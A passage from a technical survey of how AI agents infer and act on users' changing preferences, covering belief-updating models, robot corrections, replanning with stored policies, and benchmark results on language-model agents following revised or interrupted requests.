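P(T) = (0.206 × 0.8) / (0.206 × 0.8 + 0.794 × 0.1) ≈ 0.67

This time the agent buys the flight after one message. The second calculation uses a hidden Markov model, in which the agent can't see the user's type directly and the type may change at each step with known probabilities.

The drawback of allowing for change in the model is that confidence in earlier inferences fades over time. The table shows this effect at several switching rates, starting from 99% confidence in type P.

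| Chance of switching per step | Type T after one "sooner" | Type T after two in a row | Type P after five steps with no message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 20% | 68% | 90% |
| 5% | 33% | 81% | 79% |
| 20% | 67% | 92% | 54% |

At a rate of 20%, after five quiet steps the agent can guess what the user wants little better than chance. The agent also overreacts to slips. Type P users write "get me there sooner" one time in ten, so a user who has never changed her mind would regularly get an expensive flight. An agent that used this rate from the beginning could never have become 99% sure, because its confidence would level off at about 93% however often she asked it to keep things cheap.

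A 2% rate seems a better compromise for messages sent a few minutes apart, because one odd message doesn't change the ticket but two do. It would be too low for trips months apart. The rate should therefore depend on how much time has passed and what has happened, which a count of messages doesn't capture.

### Other ways to forget

A simpler method uses a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1, which weakens the old belief before each update:

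new P(w) ∝ P(message | w) × old P(w)^λ

With λ = 1, the agent forgets nothing. With λ = 0.5, odds of 99 to 1 shrink to about 10 to 1, and the message raises the probability of type T to 45%. The designer doesn't have to specify which types a user is likely to switch to. But the belief moves towards equal probabilities for all types, even if the agent knows that most of its users are type P.

*Online Intention Prediction via Control-Informed Learning* (2026) discards old data more abruptly. Its algorithm estimates where a moving agent is heading from only a limited window of recent observations. This works for a vehicle whose latest movements reveal its destination, but it could lose a traveller's single remark, made at the start, that she can't sleep on trains.

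*Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) compares models of fixed and changeable goals by having four algorithms track a target that headed for three goals in turn. All four identified the first goal. When the target changed course, the two that treated the goal as a hidden Markov state recovered quickly, while the two that assumed a fixed goal failed to react. The test conditions favoured the changeable models, since the goal did change twice and the target gave steady evidence about it.

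An ordinary hidden Markov model gives a user the same chance of switching intention whether her last hour was quiet or full of delays. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace this fixed chance with a small neural network that estimates the current intention from the history of observations. Their model predicted unseen behaviour better than the alternatives on a simulated grid and on recordings of mice in a maze and robots handling objects. The researchers suggest that animals and artificial agents both switch between distinct goals. Better prediction is only indirect evidence for this, because a flexible model may divide smooth changes in behaviour into separate "intentions". The model also learns from a set of recorded demonstrations, whereas a new user of a trip agent has supplied only a few messages.

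Drift also makes carefully chosen questions less useful. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people whose preferences changed partway through an interview. Methods that selected informative questions recovered well from small changes and often from early ones. As the change grew, their advantage over random questions shrank, presumably because they had selected questions using an estimate of the person's preferences that was now wrong.

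### Callers who changed their minds

Telephone systems have an added difficulty, because an apparent change of mind may be a speech-recognition error. Dialogue state tracking means keeping an up-to-date estimate of what the caller wants. Early contests in it assumed that what the caller wanted, such as a particular bus journey, stayed the same during a call. *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) reports on a contest that dropped this assumption. Callers looked for a restaurant by area, price range and type of food, and about 40% of them changed at least one of these, nearly always the food. The speech-recognition software got more than a quarter of the words in the test calls wrong.

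Suppose it hears "Chinese" with a confidence of 0.9 and, later in the call, "Italian" with a confidence of 0.7. One of the organisers' baseline systems keeps the value with the highest confidence so far, so it continues to look for Chinese food. Their "focus" baseline reduces old beliefs only as far as it has heard something new:

new P(v) = (1 − total confidence in all values heard this turn) × old P(v) + confidence in *v* this turn

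Chinese falls to 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and Italian rises to at least 0.7. The paper prints the rule without the "1 −", which must be an error, because the system would then erase all earlier values whenever the caller didn't mention food. Unlike the hidden Markov model with a fixed switching rate, this rule leaves the values unchanged while the caller is silent.

Henderson and colleagues measured how often each system's best guess about all the caller's constraints was right. The first baseline scored 61.9%, the focus baseline 71.9% and the best of 31 entries 78.4%. A system that always chose correctly among the values suggested by the speech software would have scored 85.0%, which means that many of the remaining errors came from speech recognition.

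The contest didn't test whether a system could tell why a caller had changed her request. Its standard scoring treated the most recently stated value as correct, so a slip counted as the caller's real wish until she corrected it. The organisers also prompted many of the changes by asking callers to find a second restaurant or giving them a request that no restaurant could meet. This hardly matters in a restaurant search, because the system can easily search again, but an agent that has already bought a ticket should be more cautious about acting on the latest message.

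The robot test *DeRail* (2026) has a similar limit. It starts a simulated arm on one of ten tasks and then gives it the instruction for another, covering all 90 ordered pairs. Success depends only on finishing the new task. The new instruction completely replaces the old goal, so the robot never has to work out what kind of change the person is making.

### Corrections by hand

People can also correct a robot without words, by pushing it. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup too high above a table and someone presses it down. A conventional controller gives way and then returns to its original path, so the person has to keep pushing. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat the push as evidence about the person's weights, which they assume stay fixed during the task. The robot does the following:

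1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, to estimate the path that the person wants.
2. It compares the features of the two paths, such as height above the table.
3. It adds α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path) to its weights, where α sets how fast it learns.
4. It plans the whole path again with the new weights.

A robot that stops after step 1 changes only the nearby part of its path, so the push has a narrow scope. In one simulation, a person wanted the robot to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. A robot that learned from the pushes followed the desired path by itself after four of them, while one that only bent its path needed more pushes and more effort from the person.

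In a study with ten people and a real robot arm, participants rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1 out of 7 when it learned from their pushes and 1.7 when it didn't. They also spent less time and force correcting the robot when it learned, but they didn't find it any more predictable.

Someone pushing the robot may also change something by accident. If she tilts the cup while pressing it down, the robot may learn that she wants it tilted. Losey and colleagues therefore tested a version that, after each push, changes only the weight for the feature the push altered most. Twelve people used both versions. When the cup's height and angle both needed correcting, the one-weight version learned the weights more accurately. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the angle unchanged but learned the height less well. In both cases it made fewer updates in the wrong direction,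 although people spent about as much time and force on it as on the other version.

The one-weight rule could seriously mislead a trip agent. Suppose the user replaces the night train with the day train from the earlier example, which is three hours faster, costs €15 more and requires two changes. If the agent scales each feature from 0 to 1 across the five available trips, the two trains differ by 0.25 in travel time, 0.15 in price and 1 in number of changes, so the agent would conclude that she likes changing trains. If it updated all the weights at once, it would also conclude that she likes faster trips and higher prices. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) reduces the guesswork by asking users which features matter to them as well as which option they prefer.

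In both robot studies, the researchers showed participants the path they were supposed to want. Every push was therefore either an intended correction or a clumsy one, so the results don't show how the method would handle preferences that drift.

### Poor planning that looks like a new goal

Sometimes a user seems to change her mind when she has only planned badly. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) study this in a maze where a player needs keys to open doors and reach one of three gems. In one example, the player picks up a key, walks on, and turns back to fetch a second key. She may not have noticed earlier that she needed two keys, but an observer might think she has switched to a different gem.

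Their method assumes the player has one fixed goal and a limited ability to plan. She searches for a plan until she runs out of patience, follows what she has found, and then searches again. The system keeps many hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As she moves, it extends the hypotheses and gives more weight to those that predicted the move. It drops unlikely ones but can bring a goal back if she starts to approach it.

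Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the method's guesses with those of eight people watching the same ten players. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that assumes people plan perfectly but sometimes take a wrong step. In the example with two keys, the standard method continued to rate the wrong gem as the most likely goal after the player turned back, because it treated turning back as random error. Eight people is a small sample, but this explanation for the difference is convincing.

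If a user looks at flights, returns to trains and then looks at flights again, a trip agent should therefore consider that she may be comparing options badly before it concludes that she has changed her mind twice. But the method can make the opposite mistake, because it assumes that the user's goal is fixed and so has to explain a real change of mind as bad planning. It also considers only a short list of final goals, a limitation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. A practical system would need to allow for both explanations and treat a change of mind as more likely when no reasonable planning mistake would explain what the user did.

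### Preferences that react to events

People often change what they want because of something that has just happened. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives the example of a normally patient driver. After another car cuts in front of her, she wants to drive more aggressively at the next junction. A method that compares isolated pairs of video clips and assumes fixed preferences would treat her two choices as noise.

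Bıyık instead joins the comparisons into a sequence. The user watches a short traffic scene, chooses between two ways it could continue, and then chooses between two continuations of the one she picked. Her preferences can therefore change within a single query. The model gives her several modes, such as calm and rushed, each with its own weights. After she sees scene *q*, the probability that she moves from mode *m* to mode *m′* is

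P(m′ | m, q) ∝ exp(U_m′(q)) × G(m, m′)

U_m′(q) measures how strongly the scene draws her towards the new mode, and the system learns both this and the weights from her answers. The designer uses a table, G, to set which switches are possible or likely. If G allows no switches, the user stays in one mode, as in a fixed-preference model. The designer can also let her move from calm to neutral but not straight from calm to aggressive.

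For the trip agent, a missed connection would then make type T more likely, while a quiet hour would not. But in the model's simplest form, with two modes and equal values throughout G, the previous mode *m* drops out of the formula. The user's current mode then depends only on the scene she has just watched, however clearly she showed a different mode before it. The system also has more to learn, because it has to find the weights for every mode and the events that trigger each switch. A trip agent may never ask one person enough questions to do that.

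### When to ask for confirmation

All these methods depend on assumptions about how often people change their minds and how often they make mistakes, and a wrong assumption can lead to large losses. Suppose the agent has already bought the night train ticket, changing it carries a penalty of 5, and asking a question carries a penalty of 1, as before. If the user answers correctly, asking is worthwhile when the probability of type T is between 33% and 91%.

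Under the fixed-preference model, that probability is 7%. An answer is worth only 0.2, so the agent ignores her message without asking about it. Under the model with a 20% switching rate, the probability is 67% and an answer is worth 2.0, so the agent asks. If it couldn't ask, it would keep the train, since changing the ticket is worthwhile only when the probability is above 79%. Allowing for drift is therefore less risky when the agent can confirm. If the message was a slip, the agent has asked an unnecessary question instead of changing a ticket she wanted to keep. The fixed-preference model's mistakes are harder to catch, because the user may not find out that the agent has ignored her.

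When a user asks for a different flight, the agent can state the cost and ask her to confirm: "The flight costs €80 more, plus a change fee. Shall I switch?" This will reveal a slip, and if she says yes, the agent can change the ticket without knowing whether she learned something new, was correcting a mistake, or her preference had drifted. It should ask for the reason only if a later choice depends on it, for example if the location of a meeting would decide which hotel to book.

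## Replanning after preferences change

By the time the user confirms that she wants the flight, the agent already holds a train ticket and perhaps a hotel room. The best plan for her revised preferences has to start from those bookings.

### The best plan from here

Let s_t be the state when the user revises their preferences, and w′ the revised weights. V\*(s, w) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can earn from state *s* for a user with weights *w*. The agent should follow the policy that achieves V\*(s_t, w′). Its past actions matter only through their effects on s_t, such as the tickets it holds, the money left and the hours until departure.

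A late revision usually leaves the user worse off than an early one. The loss due to lateness is

loss = V\*(s₀, w′) − [G + V\*(s_t, w′)]

where G is the reward the agent has already collected, scored with the new weights. It is often negative, because most of what happens early in a task is spending.

In the trip example, a type T user would have got 10 from a flight booked at the start, but she gets only 5 if the agent has to change a train ticket first, so the loss is 5. The loss never exceeds 8, because the agent can always keep the train, which is worth 2 to her. How much she loses depends on what kind of action the agent took:

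| Kind of action | What the agent can do afterwards | Example | Loss for a user who turns out to be type T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Restore the earlier options for free | Ticket with free cancellation | 0 |
| Compensable | Make up for the action at a price | Ticket that costs 5 to change | 5 |
| Irreversible | Nothing that makes up for it | The night train has left with her on board | 8 |

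The same action can move down this table as time passes. A ticket may be free to cancel until tomorrow evening, cost 5 to change after that, and allow no changes after departure. The loss counts only value, unlike the fraction of committed actions that Gulati and colleagues use, so reading ten pages of hotel reviews adds nothing to it.

A large loss doesn't prove that the agent should have asked sooner. If the user's preference changed after the agent bought the train ticket, she would still have chosen the train if asked earlier.

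### Sunk costs and switching costs

This example uses the earlier fares and travel times (€60 and 12 hours for the night train, €140 and four hours for the flight) and assumes that the railway gives no refunds. The table shows the combined money and time the user would still have to spend on each option.

| Value of an hour | Train, before buying | Flight, before buying | Train, ticket bought | Flight, ticket bought |
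|---|---|---|---|---|
| €14 | €228 | €196 | €168 | €196 |
| €20 | €300 | €220 | €240 | €220 |

At €20 an hour, the agent should switch to the flight even after buying the train ticket. If it counted the €60 as money wasted by switching, the flight would seem to cost €280 and the agent would wrongly keep the train. The €60 is a sunk cost because the user has paid it whichever way she travels. Switching costs are different because she can still avoid them. Here the switching cost is the €140 fare, and in other cases it might be a change fee or an hour on the phone to a hotel.

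Before buying the train ticket, the agent should choose the flight if the user values an hour at more than €10. After buying it, the agent should switch to the flight only if she values an hour at more than €17.50. At €14, it would have booked the flight at the start but should now keep the train. Keeping the train correctly follows her revised preferences, even though the agent may seem to be ignoring them.

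This gap also protects against switching back and forth between plans. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) notes that some recent agents have special guards against "plan thrashing", or changing plans too often. When changing plans causes a real loss, an agent that accounts for that loss already has some protection.

### Starting over or repairing the old plan

An agent can discard the rest of its plan and compute a new one from the current state, which planning researchers call replanning from scratch. It can also repair the plan by keeping most of the steps and replacing those that no longer fit. If the user switches to the flight, a repair might replace the ticket and the hotel near the station but keep the dinner reservation.

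Plan repair goes back to the early days of robotics, when the STRIPS robot system of 1972 had a program that recognised when a plan had failed and tried to return to it, according to *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014). In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) later considered changed goals as well as unexpected events, and used "stability" to mean the similarity between the new plan and the old one. In one of their test domains, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0%, according to *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) reports that they also found repair produced new plans faster.

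However, repair has no general advantage in speed. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, found no provable efficiency gain from reusing an old plan in the worst case. Repair can even be strictly harder than planning afresh if the planner must keep as much of the old plan as possible, presumably because this is an extra requirement. These worst-case results are compatible with repair being faster on typical problems.

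The better argument for repairing the existing plan is that a user who has already checked it has less to check again. But the number of changed steps is a poor measure of how much a revision affects her. An agent can reorder twenty fare searches without affecting her, while replacing one paid ticket may cost €140. It would do better to assign a penalty to each change, including her effort in checking it, and subtract the total from the new plan's value.

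When a user's preferences change, the current plan may still work but no longer be the best one. If a strike cancels the night train to Vienna, the plan fails and the agent can identify which step to repair. If the user instead decides that time matters more, the train still gets her there, so a repair method that looks only for failed steps would find nothing to fix. The agent has to score the old plan again with the new weights and compare it with alternatives.

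### Rescoring stored policies

This scoring can be very fast if the agent has kept the right records. The reward is a sum of weights times features, so the value of a policy is too:

V(π, w) = w₁F₁(π) + w₂F₂(π) + …

F₁(π) is the total amount of the first feature that policy π produces on average, for example the total price of the trip. Working out these totals may take a long simulation, but they don't depend on the weights. When the weights change, the agent multiplies each stored total by its new weight and adds the results.

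In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, store expected feature totals for every state and action. These totals, called the successor features ψ(s, a) of a policy, are what the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows that policy, with later features counting slightly less. The action's value under weights *w* is the sum of each weight times the matching entry of ψ(s, a).

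Suppose the agent also has to book the journey home, and the flight back costs €220. The agent has stored a cheap policy, which takes the train both ways and is best when the user values an hour at €5, and a fast policy, which flies both ways and is best at €30. The user now says an hour is worth €14.

| First action, then policy | Total price | Total hours | Cost at €14 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
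| Train out, then cheap policy | €120 | 24 | €456 |
| Train out, then fast policy | €280 | 16 | €504 |
| Flight out, then cheap policy | €200 | 16 | €424 |
| Flight out, then fast policy | €360 | 8 | €472 |

The agent books the flight out. In Vienna it compares the stored policies again and takes the train home, for a total of €424. Neither stored policy would have made this trip, and it is €32 better than the better of the two. Barreto and colleagues call the rule generalised policy improvement:

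in state *s*, take the action *a* with the highest value of [max over stored policies i of w′ · ψᵢ(s, a)]

The resulting policy is provably at least as good as every stored policy if the stored totals are accurate. It can be better than all of them when different stored policies are best in different states, as they are here.

Because the totals are calculated for a state, they exclude sunk costs. If the user already holds the non-refundable train ticket, the total for taking the train both ways includes only the €60 still to pay for the journey home, and the cost in the first row falls to €396. The agent then keeps the train in both directions.

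A second theorem limits the loss compared with the best policy for the new weights:

loss ≤ [2 / (1 − γ)] × (φ_max × distance from w′ to the nearest stored weights + ε)

Here γ is the discount factor, φ_max is the largest possible size of the features in one step, and ε is the largest error in the stored policies' estimated values. The bound supports the intuition that an agent should perform well under preferences close to ones it has planned for. It is loose for long tasks, because the multiplier is 40 when γ is 0.95 and 200 when γ is 0.99. It is more useful for deciding which policies to store. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding a new policy only when the new weights are far enough from all the stored ones.

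In the first test of the method, a simulated agent had to cross four rooms and pick up objects on the way. The value of each kind of object changed every 20,000 steps, creating 250 tasks. The method's average return was more than double that of an earlier way of reusing old policies, whose return was about twice that of learning without reuse. In a second test, a simulated robot arm practised reaching for four targets and also improved at reaching for eight others that it had never practised. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) and *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (2022) continue this work by studying which policies are worth storing.

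### When the weights keep changing

The idea of storing policies for changing preferences is older than successor features. Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, observed that although there are infinitely many possible weights, a small number of policies may cover them well. When the weights change, their agent does the following:

1. It stores its current policy with that policy's total for each objective.
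2. It rescores all the stored policies with the new weights.
3. It starts from the best one and improves it by further learning.

They showed that this works on a network-routing problem and on a version of Buridan's ass, the fable of a donkey that can't choose between two equal piles of hay.

Both problems were small enough to list every state in a table. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) developed a method for agents that learn from images. They trained a single neural network that takes the preference weights as an input, so changing those weights immediately changes its choices. To keep it from forgetting old preferences, they trained it on each past experience twice, once with the current preference weights and once with a random choice from earlier ones.

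Their test was a video game in which a cart mines two ores and the price of each ore changes. In one version, the prices jumped every 50,000 steps. In the other, they drifted continually, reaching a new target every ten episodes. These are the average losses per episode over the last 250,000 steps, when every agent also kept a varied store of past experience:

| Agent | Rare, large changes | Frequent, gradual changes |
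|---|---|---|
| One network, trained for current weights only | 0.207 | 0.319 |
| A separate stored network for each useful policy | 0.063 | 0.709 |
| One network that takes the weights as input | 0.068 | 0.064 |

Storing separate networks worked well when the preference weights changed rarely. When they changed often, no network had enough time to learn accurate values. The agent then discarded good new policies in favour of old ones whose values it overestimated.

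Later work has applied these ideas to communication networks. *Dynamic and Distributed Routing in IoT Networks based on Multi-Objective Q-Learning* (Vaishnav, Donta and Magnússon, 2025) describes a network of battery-powered devices that normally saves energy but must put reliability first during an emergency. *Dynamic Preference Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Internet Network Management* (Heo, 2025) reports that agents trained with changing preferences handled a variety of preferences significantly better than agents trained with fixed preferences.

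These results are better evidence of how quickly an agent can find a new policy than of how much is lost when a revision comes late. The cart always gets another episode, so a bad trip under the old prices does little harm under the new ones. A traveller who has the wrong ticket can't repeat the journey. She also changes her mind once or twice, not every 50,000 steps, so the agent would need nearly all its training before it started working with her.

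### Planning for revisions that have not happened yet

An agent that expects a revision can prepare for it by keeping options open. Suppose the user is type P now, with a 25% chance of becoming type T before she travels. A train ticket that costs 5 to change gives her 10 if she stays type P and 5 if she becomes type T, so it is worth

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 5 = 8.75

A ticket that she can change for free is worth 10 either way, so the agent should pay up to 1.25 more for it. If she had a 50% chance of becoming type T, flexibility would be worth 2.5. Its value falls again when a change of type is nearly certain, because the agent would then book the flight.

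Economists have a formal account of this behaviour. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a set of options and later pick one option from it. A person has a preference for flexibility if she considers a set at least as good as any smaller set it contains. She may also strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone, which makes no sense if she already knows what she will want. Kreps proved that, under certain conditions, such a person acts as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. With explicit probabilities, the value of a set *x* is

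V(x) = Σ p(s) × [max over b in x of U(b, s)]

where *s* runs over her possible future preferences and U(b, s) is the value of option *b* if she turns out to have preferences *s*. For the traveller, the night train alone is worth 8, the flight alone 5.5 and the choice between them 10.

Kreps considered one later choice, but a trip may involve several. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends his approach to sequences of choices. In its model, beliefs about the next taste can depend on the current one, much as in the hidden Markov model of a user who switches type.

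White (1984), in *Sequential Decision Making under Uncertain Future Preferences*, built a planning model in which the weights can change within limits from step to step, and illustrated it with someone seeking a promotion. White considered three assumptions about the next weights: they are the worst possible ones for the decision maker, the most helpful ones, or the result of chance. In the trip example, the user may end up as either type, and changing a ticket costs 5. Under the worst-case assumption, she always comes to want the ticket the agent didn't buy, so either ticket has a value of 5 and a free change would be worth 5. Under the helpful assumption, she always comes to want the ticket the agent bought, so a free change is worth nothing. With the 25% chance that she wants the other ticket, a free change is worth 1.25.

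The worst-case assumption would make an agent buy flexibility that most users never need. But estimating a probability requires evidence, and an agent seldom has much about how often one person changes her mind. It can at least use White's model to check whether the decision depends on the assumption. If a flexible ticket costs 6 more, it isn't worth buying under any of the three assumptions. In a larger task, a system can make the same check by adding the user's current preferences to the state, as *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* does, and planning under several assumptions about how those preferences change.

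Future tastes may also become more predictable. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, derive a theory in which the set of a person's possible future tastes never grows. This fits someone who is discovering what she likes, and it implies that flexibility matters most early in the task. The theory doesn't cover a traveller who gets bad news on the morning of departure and now wants something she would never have considered.

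Not everyone wants more options. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) allows for people who sometimes prefer commitment, because they expect to be tempted, because commitment helps them in dealing with others, or because a long list of options is hard to think about. A user who has promised herself to stay within a budget may want a ticket she can't upgrade. An agent that always keeps her options open would override that preference to protect her others.

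### Asking while the plan is still taking shape

Flexibility is most useful when the user can't yet tell what she will want. If she already knows, a question may be cheaper, especially before the agent has bought anything. Das, Doppa and colleagues (2018), in *Preference-Guided Planning*, put such questions inside a hierarchical planner, which breaks a large task into smaller ones until each is a single action. Building a house, for example, becomes building a foundation, walls and a roof. The planner often has several methods for breaking up the same task, and it asks when it can't tell which is best:

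1. It tries out each method for a few steps and scores it by the length of the resulting plan and the number of goals still unmet.
2. It adds 1 to the score for each stated preference in favour of the method and subtracts 1 for each one against it.
3. It converts the scores to probabilities and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread.
4. If the entropy is above 0.5, it asks a human expert and scores the methods again.

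When two methods are equally good, the entropy is 0.69 in natural units, so the planner asks the expert. If the expert favours one and rejects the other, the favoured method's probability rises to 88% and the entropy falls to 0.37.

The expert answers with an if-then rule and decides how widely it applies. She can say that the hole must be deeper than ten feet, or that any foundation must be a third of the height of the house. Specifying where a rule applies could also help with revisions. A trip planner could apply "get me there sooner" to the outward journey or to the whole trip, which would determine which part of the plan to revise.

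Das and colleagues tested the planner on 12 domains, including the card game Freecell, a satellite problem and a new version of a block-stacking problem, allowing ten minutes per run. In every domain, it solved more problems than planners that received all their preferences in advance, asked for them at random or had none. Its plans were also the shortest on average. When a preference applied, it changed the planner's decision 86.88% of the time, compared with 77.17% for those given in advance. Some of the preferences given in advance concerned situations that never arose.

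The researchers acted as the expert themselves, so the results don't show how ordinary users would do. The preferences were also advice on how to find a short plan, which is different from what a traveller wants from a trip. Das and colleagues argue that asking early reduces the expected cost, but they assume that an early answer corrects as many errors as a late one. That may not hold for users who learn from seeing their options. The planner also hadn't started carrying out the plan, so it could undo a bad choice without penalty.

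### Revisions that the model can't represent

Rescoring fails when the user brings up something that the agent never recorded. If she wants to avoid a particular airport but the stored totals cover only price, hours and connections, no new weights can express this preference. The agent can look up the airports and add a column if it is comparing a handful of itineraries, but if it is comparing policies learned over millions of steps, it would have to run each policy again to find out how often that policy uses the airport.

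*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that performance guarantees are possible even for rewards that the stored features can't exactly represent. This helps if the old features nearly capture the new preference, as when almost every trip through that airport also involves an extra change, but it helps little if the two are unrelated.

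Deadlines cause a less obvious failure. Suppose one policy always arrives at 14:50, and another arrives at 14:00 or 15:30 with equal probability. Their average arrival times are only five minutes apart, but a user with a meeting at 15:00 would miss it half the time with the second policy. The agent can't account for this by changing the weight on average arrival time. It would need "arrived by 15:00" as a separate feature, recorded before the user mentioned the meeting.

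Stored totals are also valid only if the world still works as it did when the agent computed them. If a strike has closed the line, the totals for the night train are wrong even if the agent knows the user's weights exactly. In all these cases, the agent should plan again from its current state, with the new feature or fact included. A language-model agent usually keeps its plan as text, so replanning includes dropping assumptions left over from the old request.

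## How well language-model agents follow a changed goal

Language-model agents often hold on to these old assumptions. In one run, an agent was using a map website to compare walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. It had filled in the starting point and clicked "Go" when the user added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old address in the "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In a successful run of the same task, it changed the field and recalculated both routes before answering.

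### Interrupting agents on the web

The map example comes from Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*. Their test, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on five kinds of website: a forum, a code-hosting service, a map, an online shop and the system for managing a shop. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each request so that something was wrong with it, and wrote a message from the user that put it right. The researchers then checked the results by hand. The messages come in three types:

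- an addition supplies a detail that the request left out;
- a revision corrects a wrong detail;
- a retraction withdraws a requirement that the user doesn't need.

Zou and colleagues let each agent finish the faulty request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run, usually inserted the message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue from there. An agent succeeded if it did what the corrected request asked. The table shows success rates from April 2026 without and with the message. It uses the main text's outcome labels because the appendix mistakenly reverses their definitions for revisions and retractions.

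| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13%, 55% | 2%, 54% | 30%, 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13%, 44% | 4%, 41% | 26%, 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8%, 38% | 5%, 37% | 18%, 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12%, 30% | 2%, 26% | 16%, 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8%, 27% | 1%, 26% | 20%, 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8%, 22% | 2%, 18% | 13%, 19% |

Each model succeeded about equally often with all three types of message, but how often it would have succeeded without the message depended on the type. An agent that is never told a detail is wrong nearly always fails, but an unnecessary requirement may do no harm. For example, if the cheapest train happens to be direct, an agent looking for the cheapest direct train will still find it.

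Agents that adapted usually did so quickly. Zou and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed within *k* actions of the message, and most successes came within the first ten. With additions, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within 30.

Additions changed the average number of actions by less than one for every model. They had a larger effect on the amount of text generated, which rose by 38 tokens (short pieces of text) for Qwen3 and 1,699 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of this extra text was wasted. On tasks where Haiku failed both with and without the message, it wrote 2,624 more tokens on average when it received the message. Retractions shortened the average run for Claude Opus 4.5 from 20.2 actions to 12.1. The uninterrupted agent was still trying to meet a requirement that the user had withdrawn, and it may have spent many actions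 looking for something that didn't exist, so the shorter runs don't mean the interruption made the task easier than a correct request would have.

### Late facts and real changes of mind

In every InterruptBench task, the faulty request and the message together mean the same as the original task, so the user is correcting or completing the request rather than changing the goal. Zou and colleagues also describe the messages as informational, meaning that they don't invalidate the agent's earlier progress. An agent faces a harder problem when a traveller changes her mind after it has bought a ticket.

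InterruptBench also lacks runs in which the agent knows the full request from the start. Gulati and colleagues included such runs in their timing experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 45% of the tasks with additions, but it might have failed many of them even with the full request from the start. The results show that agents use late messages, but not how much the delay hurts their performance.

Success also rose with the number of interruptions when a request had several faults. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 5.5% of these tasks with no interruptions, 21.2% with one, 36.4% with two and 41.8% with three. Each interruption supplied facts that the agent needed, so the increase doesn't show that interruptions themselves help.

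When the whole request is restored, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 52% to 55% with one message but 42% with three, and DeepSeek V3.1 scores 26% to 30% with one but 21% with three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 do about as well either way. Several updates therefore seem to lower some models' scores more than others', although the two sets of requests had different faults and may not be equally hard.

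Zou and colleagues also varied when the message arrived, and conclude that large models do better with later interruptions while smaller ones do worse. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 47% when the message came 20% of the way through the run to 57% when it came at 80%. The evidence on smaller models is unreliable, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 have identical scores on all five websites at three of the four timings, which is almost certainly a copying error. Haiku also scores 28% in this test for messages at the 60% mark, but 37% or more for every type of message in the main results.

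### Acknowledging a new goal and achieving it

Customers often move from one request to another in a single conversation. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents follow these changes, using 315 customer-service tasks in banking, retail and air travel. A language model plays the customer, with one of five personalities and a list of goals, such as proving identity, reviewing transactions and disputing a charge. The customer moves to the next goal after a helpful reply, after four turns on the same goal, or when the agent asks if there is anything else.

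Rana and colleagues count the turns from each change of goal until the agent acknowledges it, until it first uses a relevant tool, and until it achieves the new goal. If the customer changes goal at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5. However, an agent counts as having "recovered" if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, even if it never achieves that goal.

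They score task success separately, giving 45% of the marks for correct actions, 30% for expected behaviour and 25% for telling the customer what she needs to know. These are the results for the newly written airline tasks, from October 2025:

| Model | Changes of goal recovered from | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 40.0% |

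GPT-4o recovered from more changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but did worse on the tasks themselves. On the new retail tasks, it recovered from 88% of changes, but 89% of its tool calls were redundant, mostly repeated lookups. The 48.6% figure for Gemini is doubtful because, according to the appendix, the researchers ran out of credits before assessing its recovery on the new airline tasks. Gemini's low ranking is more credible, since it also had the lowest recovery rate on the new retail tasks, at 53.5%.

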